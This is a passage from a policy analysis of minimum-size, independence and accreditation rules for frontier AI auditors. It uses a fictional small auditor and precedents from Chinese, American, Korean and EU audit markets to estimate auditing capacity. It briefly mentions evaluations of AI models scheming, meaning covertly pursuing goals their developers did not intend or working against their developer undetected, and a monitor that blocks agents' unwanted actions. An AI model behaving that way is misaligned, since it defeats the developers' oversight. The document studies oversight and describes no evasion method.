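| 25 per cent | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| 20 per cent | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| 15 per cent | 7 | 12 | 1 |
| 10 per cent | 10 | 17 | 1 |
| 5 per cent | 20 | 33 | None |

Larkfield would only just pass at 25 per cent, because it would breach the cap as soon as one client paid slightly more than the others. At 15 per cent, the market could support only one specialist firm, and developers would have no alternative if it did poor work. Twelve may also be too high an estimate. The four developers in the Irregular incidents all earn far more than $500 million a year, but if only two others did, no auditor whose only income came from frontier audits could comply with a 15 per cent cap.

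Auditors with other business could easily meet the cap. Larkfield could keep its four clients if it earned another $2.7 million a year elsewhere, for example by testing chatbots for banks. A global accounting firm would meet the cap without changing anything, since even a very large AI developer would provide a tiny share of its income. But the partner in charge of the developer's account might depend on it completely, and the firm might also be selling the developer tax advice. A cap measured across the firm would miss both problems.

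Accountants' ethics rules also treat reliance on one client's fees as a threat to independence, but crossing their thresholds generally triggers safeguards before it forces the auditor to resign. AI regulators could likewise require an auditor that gets more than 15 per cent of its fees from one client to disclose the figure and pay an outside reviewer to check its conclusions before it signs. For a 300-person-day audit, a 15-day review would add 5 per cent to the labour, which Larkfield could manage. New auditors might be exempt for their first few years, because every firm starts with one client.

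The regulator can also make it harder for a client to punish an honest auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The standard terms could include a three-year minimum that the developer can't cut short without the regulator's consent. Larkfield could then report a serious fault in the first year and still collect the fees for the other two.

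## What minimum requirements did in other audit markets

The rules on AI auditors are too new to show how minimum requirements work in practice. Governments decided years ago who may audit listed companies or certify medical devices, so those markets have longer records. When the number of auditors falls after such a rule, the count alone doesn't show whether the bad firms left or only the small ones. Clients may also wait longer for the remaining firms, even if all of them are good.

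### China's 200-accountant rule

In China, an accounting firm's size used to largely determine whether it could audit listed companies. Until 2012 a firm needed 80 certified public accountants and 16 million yuan of yearly revenue. Insurance Journal (2012) reported that the government had raised these minimums to 200 accountants and 80 million yuan, then about $13 million.

The full conditions are in *关于会计师事务所从事证券期货相关业务有关问题的通知* (2007), a notice from China's Ministry of Finance and its securities regulator, the CSRC, which they revised in January 2012. At least 120 of the 200 required accountants had to have practised without a break for five years, and none could be over 65. The firm needed five years in business, 25 partners and 5 million yuan in net assets. Its insurance cover and reserve for claims had to total at least 80 million yuan. Firms that already held the qualification had until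 the end of 2013 to comply.

From its third year, a firm also had to audit at least five listed companies or earn at least 5 million yuan a year from such audits. A firm with 200 accountants and three listed clients would therefore have lost its qualification if those audits brought in less than 5 million yuan, however good its work. A firm that fell below 200 accountants could not take on listed-company work and had two months to recover. If it fell below 25 partners, the regulators withdrew its qualification, and the notice included no recovery period.

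In early 2012, 53 firms were qualified. By the end of 2019 there were 40, according to *会计师事务所从事证券服务业务辅导读本* (2021), a handbook from the Chinese Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Staff from the firms that dropped out may have kept auditing listed companies, because a firm that fell short could merge with another. The notice discouraged mergers arranged only to meet the minimums by usually making a firm that qualified by absorbing another wait a year before applying.

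The institute was also encouraging mergers separately from the threshold. In 2012 CICPA announced that a firm entering the national top 15 for the first time would get back a quarter of that year's membership fees. International Accounting Bulletin described a merger between Wu Zhou Song De, with 260 CPAs, and Hua Yin, with 200, both of which already had enough accountants to meet the 2012 rule. The managing partner of the merged firm said it ranked 18th in China and should soon be 15th, the rank needed for the refund. So the threshold explains some of the fall from 53 to 40, but nobody can say how much without knowing why each firm merged or left.

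Economists have a reason to expect larger audit firms to be more honest. An auditor that reports a problem may lose that client, but one caught hiding a problem may lose all its clients. Suppose that every client brings the same profit, that an honest report always costs the auditor the client, and that exposure ends the business. An auditor with *n* clients keeps *n* − 1 of them if it reports the problem. If it hides the problem and the chance of exposure is *p*, it keeps *n* × (1 − *p*) on average. Honesty is therefore more profitable only if *p* is greater than 1/*n*. For Larkfield, with four clients, the chance of exposure would have to be above 25 per cent, while for a firm with 20 clients it would only have to be above 5 per cent.

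*Aggregate Quasi Rents and Auditor Independence* tested this idea on mergers between Chinese audit firms. Auditors became more willing to issue modified opinions, which depart from a clean report, but only where the merger had increased the future income they stood to lose. The effect grew with the amount. A rule that pushes small firms to merge may therefore improve their independence, but not reliably. An authority could also give Larkfield the same incentive without a merger by raising the chance of exposure, for instance by having someone repeat part of its audits.

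### After China dropped the threshold

China's new Securities Law ended the approval system on 1 March 2020. The International Bar Association's *Highlights of the new Chinese Securities Law* describes the replacement as a record system, under which an accounting firm files information with the regulators and may then do the work. This is close to registration as the term is used for California's AB 1405. The number of firms changed quickly, according to CICPA's handbook, the study *Relaxation of Access Regulations for Securities Audit and Audit Quality* and the trade journalist Golden's *Rankings report*.

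| Date | Entry rule | Firms able to audit listed companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2012 | Approval, with the minimum rising from 80 to 200 CPAs | 53 |
| End of 2019 | Approval, with at least 200 CPAs | 40 |
| November 2021 | Filing | 76 |
| April 2023 | Filing | 116 |
| May 2026 | Filing, with tougher enforcement | 102 |

The number nearly trebled in just over three years, so the threshold had probably been keeping out many firms that wanted the work. It is less clear whether those firms were good enough to do it. An official explanatory note on a draft accountancy law, *《中华人民共和国注册会计师法修订草案（征求意见稿）》修订说明*, says that some smaller and weaker firms entered after the reform, raising the risk of poor independence, competence and quality. But the note was written to justify stricter powers, and it does not measure that risk. Some Chinese research has concluded instead that the extra competition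 improved audits.

A comparison of audits before and after 2020 can't show by itself how easier entry affected audit quality. CICPA's *《关于加强从事证券服务业务会计师事务所执业质量自律监管的意见》的说明* points out that the same law sharply raised the penalties for misconduct, and that China was changing how companies list their shares at the same time. If audits improved, harsher penalties may have offset the effect of weaker entrants, and if they got worse, the cause might have been the companies that were listing.

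The number of firms recently fell to 102 even though the headcount requirement had not been restored. Kaylee Yang, president of the accounting group Crowe China, told Golden that ten firms had voluntarily given up their registration in the past year and that regulators had banned another. She said tougher enforcement had pushed out substandard firms, although Crowe competes with some of the firms that left. The founder of a smaller firm told Golden that the reforms raised costs and legal risk, which could also drive out careful firms with few clients. From January 2027, a revised law will bar limited-liability firms from auditing listed companies, and Golden expects this to shift more work to the largest firms.

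China still has a size threshold for mainland firms that want to audit H-share companies, which are mainland companies listed in Hong Kong. According to GMT8 Press, applicants in 2025 needed at least 800 CPAs and 1.5 billion yuan in revenue, plus either 100 listed clients or 250 million yuan from securities work. GMT8 Press says that the small number of authorised firms had stretched capacity and pushed up audit costs, though it gives no prices. In November 2025, with listings surging, the authorities planned to authorise two more firms, according to Caixin's *China to Expand H-Share Auditor List as Hong Kong IPOs Boom* (2025). Demand can rise within months, and even if every authorised firm is excellent, no new firm can help meet it until officials reopen the list.

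### Small American audit firms after Sarbanes-Oxley

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers the firms that audit listed companies and inspects their work. The Act set no minimum size for auditors, but many small firms left the market. DeFond and Lennox, in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (2011), counted more than 600 firms with fewer than 100 clients registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that stopped auditing such clients.

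DeFond and Lennox compared the audit firms that left the market with those that stayed. The firms that left were more likely to have avoided the profession's peer reviews, in which firms check one another's work, and to have broken the new board's rules. Peer reviewers and inspectors also reported more serious problems at these firms. After their clients moved, the new auditors were more likely to warn that a client might not survive, which DeFond and Lennox take as a sign of better auditing. On this evidence, inspection improved the market by leading the worse firms to leave.

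Some of these measures are biased towards that conclusion. A firm that plans to leave has little reason to obey a new regulator, so it may break the board's rules because it is leaving, and the breach may be weak evidence about its earlier audits. A warning that a company may not survive is usually a sign of a stricter auditor, but a company in trouble may also be more likely to need a new auditor.

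Fargher, Jiang and Yu, in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation*, looked at the clients' accounts instead. They measured discretionary accruals, which are accounting adjustments that managers can use to flatter their results, and checked whether clients later had to correct their accounts. They did not find that the departing firms were worse than the small firms that took over. *Has SOX Enhanced Non-Big 4 Auditors' Ability to Deal with Client Pressure* also used accruals, but traced low audit quality before the Act to auditors that did not register with the board. The evidence therefore mostly supports DeFond and Lennox on how the departing firms were run, but is divided on whether their clients' accounts were worse.

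Even if the leavers were worse on average, many of them may have been good firms. If 45 per cent of the 600 leavers were poor auditors, compared with 30 per cent of the firms that stayed, the regulator and the researchers would be right to call the leavers worse, but 330 competent firms would still have left. Whether that mattered would depend on whether the remaining firms could take on their clients.

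The reasons firms gave for leaving suggest that both careful and careless firms left. *Local and Regional Audit Firms and the Market for SEC Audits* found 47 local and regional firms that announced in 2002 and 2003 that they were giving up all SEC audits, up from eight in the previous two years. The count includes only firms that said so in their clients' public filings, which helps explain why it is so much lower than 600. In interviews, partners mainly blamed the prospect of stricter oversight, the rising cost of liability insurance, and closer scrutiny of the companies they audited. Firms with something to hide have more reason to fear inspection, but higher insurance premiums affect careful firms as well.

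According to the same interviews, many firms with no SEC clients in 2002 registered with the board voluntarily, so a register is a poor measure of supply. *The Landscape of Auditing in U.S. Capital Markets*, a PCAOB working paper, found that the number of registered firms fell sharply after 2010, but that most of those leaving had done little auditing of listed companies. California's register under AB 1405 could similarly list 300 auditors, of whom 20 do nearly all the work, and lose 100 names without affecting any client. An authority should therefore also count the audits that each registered firm completes.

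### South Korea's register

In November 2019, South Korea began requiring auditors of listed companies to register. According to the Financial Services Commission's *Revision to the Act on External Audit of Stock Companies* (2017), firms would have to meet requirements such as having a system for controlling audit quality. The commission had registered 40 firms by May 2022 (Asia Business Daily, *Accounting Firms Neglecting Audits of Listed Companies Face Penalties*).

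Audits became more expensive. KED Global reported that the hourly rate of the four largest firms rose about 36 per cent, from 74,000 won in late 2017 to 101,000 won. But the same reform allowed the regulator to choose the auditor for many more companies and set standards for how many hours an audit should take. Both changes would tend to raise fees, so the increase can't be attributed to registration. KED Global also reported that companies ran short of accountants as their staff left to join audit firms. South Korea responded by passing more candidates in the accounting exam, 1,100 in 2021 compared with 850 in 2018. AI safety has no similar exam, and people who leave a developer's safety team to join an auditor create a gap in the developer's own testing.

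Korea's experience requirement for the heads of registered audit firms was too broad. It accepted ten years in accounting or auditing, and some firms appointed people who had only done advisory work. In July 2026 the commission planned to require at least seven years of actual audit experience instead, and five for the executive in charge of quality, Asia Business Daily reported. The planned rule would be stricter despite requiring fewer years, because advisory work would not count. An AI rule that accepted "ten years in technology or risk management" would likewise admit people who had never audited an AI system.

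From May 2022, the commission could also assign fewer companies to a firm that neglected its quality controls, a penalty between a warning and a ban. This could suit a small market, where banning one auditor might leave some developers with none. A regulator could limit Larkfield to two clients until it fixed a problem, although the other two would still need an auditor.

### Medical-device certifiers in the European Union

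Delay is easiest to see in the EU's rules for medical devices. Manufacturers of most higher-risk devices need a certificate from a notified body before they can sell them. A 2017 regulation made every notified body reapply for designation under stricter conditions, which, like those in the AI Act, do not specify a number of staff.

Designating notified bodies took years. The *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) from their association, Team-NB, reports 18 designated bodies in 2020, 25 in 2021, 36 in 2022 and 42 in 2023. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Survey results of the 20th NB survey* (2026), which covers all of them for the European Commission, reports 53 by March 2026. The narrower field of in vitro diagnostics, such as blood tests, had only 10 bodies in early 2023 and 19 three years later.

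In November 2022, *Survey of EU notified bodies shows backlog of device applications still growing* (McCarty, 2022) reported that more than 17,000 of the old certificates would expire by the end of 2024. There were more than four applications for every one completed. According to Citeline's *Latest Numbers Show How MDR And IVDR Certificates Are Growing*, notified bodies were under pressure to do more assessments than their resources allowed. The EU relented in 2023 and let most existing devices stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk.

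Between October 2022 and February 2025, notified bodies issued about 10,200 certificates under the new rules. They might have worked faster if the original deadline had stood, and the new certificates don't replace the old ones one for one. Even so, it seems unlikely that they could have dealt with 17,000 in time.

| Month | Applications so far | Certificates so far | Applications per certificate |
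| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2021 | 1,840 | 224 | 8.2 |
| October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 | 4.1 |
| October 2023 | 17,846 | 5,599 | 3.2 |
| October 2024 | 28,037 | 10,497 | 2.7 |
| February 2026 | 32,898 | 18,010 | 1.8 |

The ratio has improved steadily, but the remaining difference of nearly 15,000 is not the number of applications still waiting. The applications include ones that manufacturers withdrew or notified bodies refused, and about 9,700 requests to change existing certificates. One application can also lead to several certificates, and a few notified bodies changed how they count.

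Waiting times are a better guide. In the 2026 survey, 62 per cent of notified bodies took 13 to 18 months from a signed contract to a certificate for a manufacturer's quality management system. When the certificate also covered the product, 51 per cent took that long and another 41 per cent took longer.

On average, the manufacturer had the file for 58 per cent of the process, according to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, a summary of the August 2025 results. At that average, a 15-month wait would include only about six months with the notified body. Many manufacturers also applied before they were ready. Only 14 of 52 notified bodies said that more than half of the submissions they received were complete.

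Notified bodies attributed 156 refusals to applications outside the scope of their designation, 131 to incomplete applications, and only 30 to their own lack of resources. The last figure understates the shortage, because an overloaded body can keep an applicant waiting or discourage it from applying without refusing it. Still, clearer applications and a better guide to which bodies could certify what would have saved time without lowering the standard for notified bodies.

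Some newly designated bodies were also slow to issue certificates. By February 2026, 13 of the 52 bodies designated for medical devices had not issued any certificate covering both a quality system and a product. Among Team-NB's 41 members, two had each issued more than 1,000 certificates under the new rules by the end of 2025, while 33 had each issued fewer than 300. The eight largest issued at least two fifths of the total.

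Patients may also have suffered lasting harm. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* cites a study by the consultancy EY, which found that more than half of the EU's device companies had cut their product ranges to cope with the complexity of the rules. But the 2017 regulation also asked manufacturers for more evidence, so the requirements for notified bodies account for only part of these cuts. The figures are good evidence of delay, but neither survey measures whether the new certificates are more reliable than the old ones, which was the aim of the reform.

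### How far the evidence applies to AI auditing

The Chinese threshold is the poorest model for AI because it suits a much larger market. China has thousands of listed companies, enough to keep 40 firms of 200 accountants busy. If twelve AI developers each needed a yearly audit of 300 person-days, 19 people working 192 days each could do all 3,600 person-days of work. A firm with 200 qualified staff would have about ten times as many people as all the audits needed, so only a large firm that earned most of its income from other work could meet the requirement.

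The shortage of replacements matters just as much. American companies whose auditors left after 2002 could choose among many other accounting firms, and their new auditors already knew how to audit accounts. If Larkfield left, another evaluator would need to find 1,200 person-days a year to serve Larkfield's four clients. Some of Larkfield's staff might join developers instead of the remaining auditors. Losing a good small firm would therefore probably do more harm in AI than it did in American accounting, even if the bad firms left too.

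DeFond and Lennox's result also depended on inspectors having written standards. PCAOB inspectors can compare an audit file with those standards, so a firm that knows it does poor work can expect to be caught. Frontier AI has no equivalent standard. Inspectors who each applied their own idea of a good audit would still impose costs on every firm, but would be less likely to drive out the ones that do poor work. The US evidence therefore supports inspecting audits of AI management systems more strongly than it supports inspecting tests of dangerous capabilities.

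The European delays are partly relevant to AI audits. A medical device can't be sold in the EU without a certificate, but Illinois doesn't require the audit before a model's release. A developer that can't find an auditor there can keep selling its model, though it may face a penalty for the missing report. Delays would be a bigger problem under a law that required models to pass an audit before release. An 18-month wait is a nuisance for the maker of a hip implant that will stay on sale for ten years, but an AI developer might have replaced its model before the certificate arrived. The EU could also let existing devices stay on sale because doctors had already used them for years. A new AI model has no such record, and postponing its audit would mean releasing it unchecked.

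The incomplete applications should worry AI regulators as well. Developers that have never been through an independent audit will probably send poor files at first, and a small auditor could spend a large part of its 300 person-days chasing documents. A British consortium is drafting a list of the information auditors need, which could help. An authority could let an auditor count its deadline from the day the developer has supplied everything on the list.

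The European figures also suggest changing how the FRONTIER Act sets its start date, which depends on when an IVO that can take a client is first licensed. A quarter of the EU's designated bodies had yet to issue a full certificate, so a licence is weak evidence that an auditor can finish an audit. The duty could instead begin once licensed IVOs had together completed, say, six trial assessments. Developers would have some reason to delay the trials, so the law should also require them to take part.

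Researchers could learn much more from an AI rule than from any of these cases if the authority recorded each auditor's clients, staff and completed audits for a year before the minimum took effect, and had someone repeat a sample of the audits. When a firm left the market, the authority could check how good its audits had been, where its staff went, and how long its clients waited for a replacement. If the minimum applied to some kinds of audit a year before others, researchers would also have a comparison group, which neither China nor the EU provided.

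## Estimating the effect on small AI auditors and new entrants

A legislature can estimate how a minimum size for auditors would affect the market before adopting it. It needs to list the organisations that audit or evaluate AI now, remove those below the proposed threshold and those with conflicts of interest, and compare the remaining capacity with the number of audits the law requires. Most of the uncertainty comes from the list, because few small firms publish their size.

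### Who audits and evaluates AI now

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, most of them at a handful of non-profits and government institutes. They estimated that METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Apollo tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that their developers did not intend. The UK AI Security Institute was much larger, with more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, but developers can't simply hire a government body.

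Headcounts like these go out of date quickly. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* put METR's staff at 20 in early 2024, and Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* put it at around 35 by September 2026. METR's website now lists 25 technical staff and seven operations staff. Apollo Research named 36 staff in July 2026, 27 of them technical. Either Apollo's headcount roughly doubled in six months or the January estimate was low.

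The list should also include SecureBio, which assesses biological risks; Transluce, which examines the inner workings of models; Gray Swan and Haize Labs, which try to break safeguards; and Irregular, which runs hacking tests. A legislature would have to ask these organisations how many people they employ and what those people can do. It should also ask how many audits each could take on, since some mainly do research.

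For accounting and certification firms, total headcount doesn't show how many employees could question a developer's safety researchers. Each of the four largest accounting firms employs more than 200,000 people worldwide and would pass any headcount threshold a legislature might consider. The list should therefore have one column for all staff and another for staff qualified to do the audit in question.

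The best-known national survey, DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), counted about 524 firms selling AI assurance in the UK, of which 84 specialised in it. The 524 firms employed about 12,600 people, an average of 24 each. Most would probably fall short of a 25-employee minimum, because a few big employers pull up the average. But the survey covers a much wider trade than frontier audits, including firms that sell software or advice. A drafter could use it to judge a rule for all AI auditors, but not one for the few that might audit OpenAI.

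### What thresholds of 10, 25 and 50 would remove

The two specialists with recent headcounts, Larkfield and a large accounting firm are enough to show how the thresholds work.

| Organisation | All staff | Technical staff | Minimum of 10 | Minimum of 25 | Minimum of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR | About 35 | 25 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Apollo Research | 36 | 27 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
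| Larkfield (fictional) | 12 | 9 | Passes on all staff, fails on technical staff | Fails | Fails |
| Large accounting firm | Over 200,000 | Unknown | Passes on all staff | Passes on all staff | Passes on all staff |

A minimum of 50 employees would exclude METR and Apollo, which have two of the longest records of testing frontier models, but admit an accounting firm that had never tested one. METR would meet a minimum of 25, but if the rule counted only technical staff, losing one person could put it in breach. Larkfield would meet a minimum of 10 unless the rule left out its three non-technical employees.

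Past headcounts show how the same rule would have affected new entrants. Beth Barnes founded METR alone in 2022. When it had 20 employees, TIME described it as the only safety-testing organisation that had partnered with leading AI companies. A minimum of 25 employees would have excluded every such organisation at that time. Apollo started in 2023 and tested OpenAI's o1 model before its 2024 release. If Apollo still had no more than 20 staff at the start of 2026, the same minimum would have kept it from doing that test as an approved auditor.

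Larkfield could try to hire enough staff to meet the threshold, but there are few candidates. Barnes told Business Insider that METR struggled to hire enough researchers despite having raised a lot of money, and it was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Larkfield would need 13 more people to reach 25. Paying them half METR's top advertised salary would cost about $3.3 million a year, and Larkfield's total income is $4 million. It could instead merge with similar firms, as some Chinese accounting firms did when their threshold rose. Three firms of Larkfield's size would have 36 staff after merging and would pass, but the market would have two fewer auditors and no more people able to do the work.

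Suppose the market for frontier audits consists of METR, Apollo and three firms of Larkfield's size. A minimum of 10 staff leaves five auditors, a minimum of 25 leaves two, and a minimum of 50 leaves none. The number of small firms is invented, and the estimate depends on it more than on anything else. If there were no small firms, raising the minimum from 10 to 25 would exclude no existing auditor, but it would still keep new small firms from entering the market.

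### Removing auditors with conflicts of interest

A conflict of interest usually bars an auditor from one client but not others, so the useful measure is the number of permitted auditor-developer pairs. Five auditors and twelve developers make 60 possible pairs before conflicts are excluded.

METR looks like the most independent of the specialists. It relies on donations, takes no money from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. But it uses large amounts of free computing credits from developers, and it has run pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Illinois bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other. If a regulator treated free credits as a financial interest, METR could be barred from auditing the developers it knows best. If all five had supplied credits, 7 of its 12 possible pairings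 with developers would remain. A drafter can prevent this by stating that access and computing supplied for an audit are not a financial interest.

Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a public mission, and setting up a team to build products. One product, Watcher, monitors coding agents and blocks unwanted actions, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). If a developer relied on Watcher as a safeguard, Apollo could not credibly audit that safeguard. Apollo also worked with OpenAI in 2025 on ways to reduce scheming, and a strict rule against reviewing one's own work might keep it from assessing those methods. Specialists who know enough to audit a solution are often asked to build one, so none of this suggests that Apollo's testing is biased.

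Large accounting firms have more of these conflicts of interest because they sell more services. Brundage and colleagues note that Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing. A firm that now advises an AI developer on tax or risk controls may have to give up that work before auditing the developer, and the advice may pay better than the audit.

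Minimum-resource thresholds do more harm when auditors have conflicts of interest, because fewer auditors remain to replace a conflicted one. If each auditor independently had a conflict with a third of developers, the chance that a given developer had nobody to hire would be 1 in 243 with five auditors and 1 in 9 with two. With two auditors and twelve developers, one or two developers would probably have no lawful auditor. Real conflicts are not independent, because the biggest developers have dealings with almost everyone. Those developers, whose audits matter most, would run out of choices first.

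### Comparing capacity with demand

Illinois requires one audit a year from each large frontier developer. With the twelve developers assumed earlier, that makes twelve audits.

Federal law could add more audit work. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) named OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as the companies that would have faced audits under the Great American AI Act. If those four count as very large developers under the FRONTIER Act, which took over that draft's safety provisions, their IVOs would have to produce eight reports a year. A single yearly audit might satisfy both the bill and Illinois law, in which case the total would be 20 jobs a year.

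This demand may arrive even if the bill stalls. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the bill's audit requirement, though not the whole bill. Developers have also begun voluntarily letting evaluators work inside their companies. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* reports that the METR team at Anthropic has six people. thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, and that Apollo would send six people for four months.

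The Apollo project offers a check on the invented figure of 300 person-days. Six people will work full time for four months, or 480 person-days at 20 working days a month, to examine four claims about whether a model could work against its developer without detection. They won't look at cyberattacks or biological weapons, so a full audit by the same methods would take longer. But the project is a pilot, and a team repeating the work next year should be faster.

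This estimate assumes that METR and Apollo could give a third of their technical staff's available time to required audits and spend the rest on research. A third may be too high for Apollo, which ranks evaluations second in its research on scheming, behind studying how scheming arises. METR, with 25 technical staff, and Apollo, with 27, would then each have time for five audits of 300 person-days a year, or three of 480. Each firm like Larkfield could do four of the smaller audits or three of the larger ones. The table counts only whole audits and ignores conflicts.

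| Minimum staff | Specialists left | Audits of 300 person-days | Audits of 480 person-days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | METR, Apollo and three small firms | 22 | 15 |
| 25 | METR and Apollo | 10 | 6 |
| 50 | None | 0 | 0 |

If each job took 300 person-days, the specialists could just cover all 20 with a minimum of 10, but with a minimum of 25 they could not cover even the 12 for Illinois. If each job took 480 person-days, they could cover the Illinois jobs with a minimum of 10, but not the federal reports as well.

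If METR and Apollo worked only on audits, they could increase their output to 33 of the smaller audits a year, or 20 of the larger. But many of the tests come from METR's measurements and Apollo's studies of deception, so the audits would eventually get worse if that research stopped.

Accounting and certification firms could fill the gap. At a minimum of 25, they would have to do ten of the 20 smaller audits, which would take 3,000 person-days, or about 16 qualified people. For the larger audits, they would have to do 14 and would need 35 qualified people. Firms of that size would need only a tiny share of their staff for this. But if they hired those people from METR, Apollo or Larkfield, total capacity would hardly change. NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) cites a comment from Anthropic that the people skilled at attacking models to find their weaknesses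 worked inside private AI labs. An accounting firm that recruited there would add to auditing capacity, though its new recruits could not immediately audit a recent employer.

Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to license competing verification organisations. That competition requires spare capacity. If auditors can complete 22 audits a year and the law requires 20, a developer can't easily leave a bad auditor, and an official will hesitate to revoke a licence because the auditor's clients would have no one else to audit them. A legislature should aim for capacity perhaps 50% above demand, which would mean 30 audits a year here.

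Capacity also depends on how thorough the law expects an audit to be. Brundage and colleagues thought outside organisations could probably provide broad coverage at the lower levels of assurance in their framework, but could not immediately do so at the highest level. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs criticised the size of METR's team at Anthropic, telling Global Security Mag that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." If he is right, each audit needs a larger team. A minimum size for the whole firm would not ensure this, because a firm of 60 could still send six people.

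### The fixed cost of accreditation

A small firm that passes the staffing rule may still struggle to pay for accreditation, because much of the cost stays the same however many audits it does. Suppose accreditation costs $200,000 a year in fees, paperwork and staff time. A firm that does two audits a year has to recover $100,000 from each, while a firm that does forty has to recover $5,000.

In the earlier figures, Larkfield earns $4 million from four audits and spends $3.6 million, so it makes $100,000 on each. The table assumes that every firm charges the same fee and makes the same profit before paying for accreditation.

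| Audits a year | Accreditation cost per audit | Profit left per audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | $100,000 | $0 |
| 4 (Larkfield) | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 10 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| 40 | $5,000 | $95,000 |

Larkfield would lose half its profit, and the firm with two audits would lose all of it. That firm couldn't easily raise its price, because a client could go to the firm with forty audits, which could cut its price by $50,000 and still make money. The example exaggerates the gap if accreditors charge large firms more, as they may when a firm has several offices or a wider scope. METR doesn't charge for its assessments, so it would have to pay out of donations. According to Business Standard, it recently secured commitments of about $71 million, so the cost would be trivial for it. The cost would fall hardest on small firms that depend on fees.

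For a new firm, waiting for accreditation may cost more than the accreditation itself. If six founders each need a $200,000 salary and can't sell an audit until an assessor approves them, a year's delay costs $1.2 million, though they could work as subcontractors in the meantime if the rules allow it. The EU took years to designate its medical-device certifiers. A legislature estimating the effect on entry should therefore ask accreditors how long approval takes as well as what it costs.

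Brundage and colleagues describe a product-testing market dominated by a handful of large organisations, partly because these organisations can spread the fixed costs of laboratories and many accreditations across product categories. New laboratories still open every year to address particular risks in new kinds of product. An AI auditing market with similar costs might develop the same way, with a few general auditors and many small specialists. This could work well if the general auditors hired the specialists, but badly if they tried to do everything themselves.

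### Whether California favours accountants

California's AB 1405 lowers some of these costs for licensed accountants by accepting their profession's own rules. According to CalMatters, it also exempts them from sending the state some of the information that other auditors must provide.

The provision favours established accounting firms over established AI evaluators. An established accounting firm already has independence checks, report templates and a regulator, so a covered AI audit adds little to its overheads. Larkfield would have to write its procedures from scratch and keep them in line with state rules. A two-person accounting practice gets the same treatment as a global firm, so the advantage does not depend on size. The legislature had a sensible reason for the exemption, which saves accountants from following two sets of ethics rules that might conflict.

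For now the advantage seems small, since AB 1405 has no competence test for entry. It could grow if the state agency later used its power to add professional standards. If the agency required at least five qualified people on each audit, for example, an accounting firm might argue that it already met the competence standard by following its own profession's code, which sets no minimum number of people. Larkfield couldn't make that argument. The agency could avoid the dispute by stating that any staffing rule applies to the audit, whoever performs it.

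### Digital Services Act audits

The four steps predict who could do the work, but not whom developers would choose. Two existing markets for algorithm audits, where auditors don't need accreditation, give some idea of developers' choices.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must have proven expertise in managing risk, technical competence and a record of objectivity. It must not have sold related non-audit services to the company it audits in the previous twelve months. The Act sets no minimum size for auditors, and no authority approves them in advance, so a small firm that meets these requirements could lawfully do the audit.

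Platforms mostly hired very large firms anyway. In the first round of reports, in late 2024, EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited several other companies. X hired FTI Consulting, a large consultancy. The non-profit foundation that runs Wikipedia was an exception and chose Holistic AI, a London start-up.

A company facing heavy fines may want a famous name on its report, and auditing a service used in every EU country requires a large staff, so a headcount rule would have excluded few auditors that platforms wanted to hire. But it could have excluded the one Wikipedia chose, and a non-profit has more reason than Google to look for a smaller auditor. To estimate a threshold's effect, a legislature should compare the market under the threshold with the market that would exist without it. If small firms would have won only two of 20 audits without the threshold,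 they lose two audits because of it, however many firms it disqualifies.

Using large auditors did not solve the problem of unclear standards. Under EU rules, each platform tells its auditor which benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, so a platform with vague benchmarks may pass more easily than one with precise benchmarks. Some auditors also gave no opinion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, often the ones the public had most reason to ask about. An accreditor could have checked how auditors worked, but it could not have told them what counts as adequate protection for teenagers on a video platform. Auditors under the FRONTIER Act would face the same difficulty in judging whether a developer's safety framework was adequate.

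### New York City's hiring-tool audits

New York City lets almost anyone carry out a much cheaper kind of audit. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The auditor must be impartial, must not have helped to build or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The law doesn't require auditors to hold a qualification, employ a minimum number of staff or register.

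Small specialists did enter this market, including Holistic AI and BABL AI, a firm in Iowa. The required work suits them because it is mostly arithmetic. An auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law doesn't require the auditor to check whether the tool picks good employees or disadvantages disabled people. An employer may keep using a tool with a poor ratio.

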